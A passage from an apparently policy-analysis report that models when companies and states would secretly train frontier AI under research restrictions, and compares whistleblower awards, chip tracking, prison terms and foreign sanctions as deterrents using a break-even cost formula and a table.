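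This is a serious problem for the dollar figures, and the major power's m* of 185 cannot be trusted, but some comparisons still hold. The large company and the state-backed company have the same V, whatever it is, and their break-even premiums differ by 75 + 0.15V. State backing therefore makes hiding more attractive for any V above zero. The budget limits are also unaffected because they do not depend on V.

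Policies can be ranked the same way. Raising exposure by ten percentage points lowers m* by a tenth of (V + L)/C, so detection matters more when V is higher. Adding $10 billion in penalties lowers m* by 10p/C, regardless of V. If V is enormous, neither will deter anyone, and only a shortage of chips or of money that can be hidden can stop the run.

The ranking of a company against a major power is less secure, because their leaders may hold quite different beliefs about V.

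### Four policies compared

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research and sorts them by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. The formula allows a rough numerical comparison of a few policies, though the results depend on the assumed strength of each policy.

| Policy and assumed strength | Large listed company | Small private company | State-backed company | Major power | Smaller state |
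|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | Would not hide | 0.2 | 6.7 | 4.3 | Would not hide |
| Whistleblower awards triple the leak rate at private companies | Would not hide | 0.2 | 6.7 | 4.3 | Would not hide |
| Chip tracking doubles the cost of hiding | Would not hide | −0.4 | 2.9 | 1.7 | Would not hide |
| One exposed run in ten leads to prison for the person in charge | Would not hide | 0.2 | 6.7 | 4.3 | Would not hide |
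| Foreign sanctions add $100 billion to L | Would not hide | 0.2 | −6 | 4.3 | Would not hide |

Whistleblower awards look useless in the table because they work best on the large company, which already obeys. They raise its p from 40% to 73% and lower its m* from −71 to −195. These figures assume that awards triple the rate at which employees report, a guess based on how much more often employees expose fraud in health care. If only 200 people knew about the run, awards would raise p from 8% to 15%, below the 21% needed to stop the company.

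In the table, awards for reporting have no effect on classified work because secrecy law forbids such reports. If a treaty protected reports to inspectors, those reports would have to raise the major power's probability of exposure from 33% to 56% for it to give up secret training.

Prison terms have a similar weakness. Suppose the founder of the small company owns 30% of it. At a premium of 0.2, hiding is worth $5.7 billion more to the company than obeying, and the founder's share of that is $1.7 billion. With a 20% chance of exposure and a 10% chance that exposure leads to prison, the founder's chance of prison is 2%. Prison would deter only a founder who would pay about $86 billion to avoid it. If V were $3 billion instead of $10 billion, that threshold would be $1.5 billion, and if every exposed run also led to prison, it would be $150 million. Prison therefore works mainly on people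 who expect a modest gain and a high chance of conviction. A head of government faces little risk of prison.

Sanctions are most effective against the state-backed company. At a 25% chance of exposure, an extra $100 billion of loss lowers its m* by 25, from 19 to below zero. The same sanctions would lower the major power's m* from 185 to 152, which is still far above its budget limit. Threatening a country's companies may therefore prevent more secret training than threatening the country itself, as long as the companies have foreign business to lose.

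Chip tracking is the only one of the four that changes the major power's answer. In the table, tracking is assumed to halve what a hidden budget can buy, and premiums are given in prices from before tracking began. The halving is based on MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which estimates that adding one criterion for registering chip clusters would nearly double the cost of an undeclared run and require five times as many sites. This estimate uses the same simulator as Rahman's, so the two are not independent.

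Tracking AI chips cannot show what a declared data centre is doing, and it works best if it starts early. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a secret data centre would become much less likely if the major powers began tracking all AI chips right away. Monitoring large payments could reduce B, with much the same effect. Scher and Thiergart expect covert projects to leave a substantial money trail, and think the financial intelligence to follow it could be ready in less than a year.

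If secrecy carries a premium of about 2, as Rahman estimates for smaller runs, a $1 billion run would cost $3 billion to do in secret. The major power could afford that today, but not if tracking doubled the cost to $6 billion. The state-backed company, with $7.7 billion, would still go ahead. Tracking would have to raise the cost to about 2.6 times today's $3 billion to stop the company as well.
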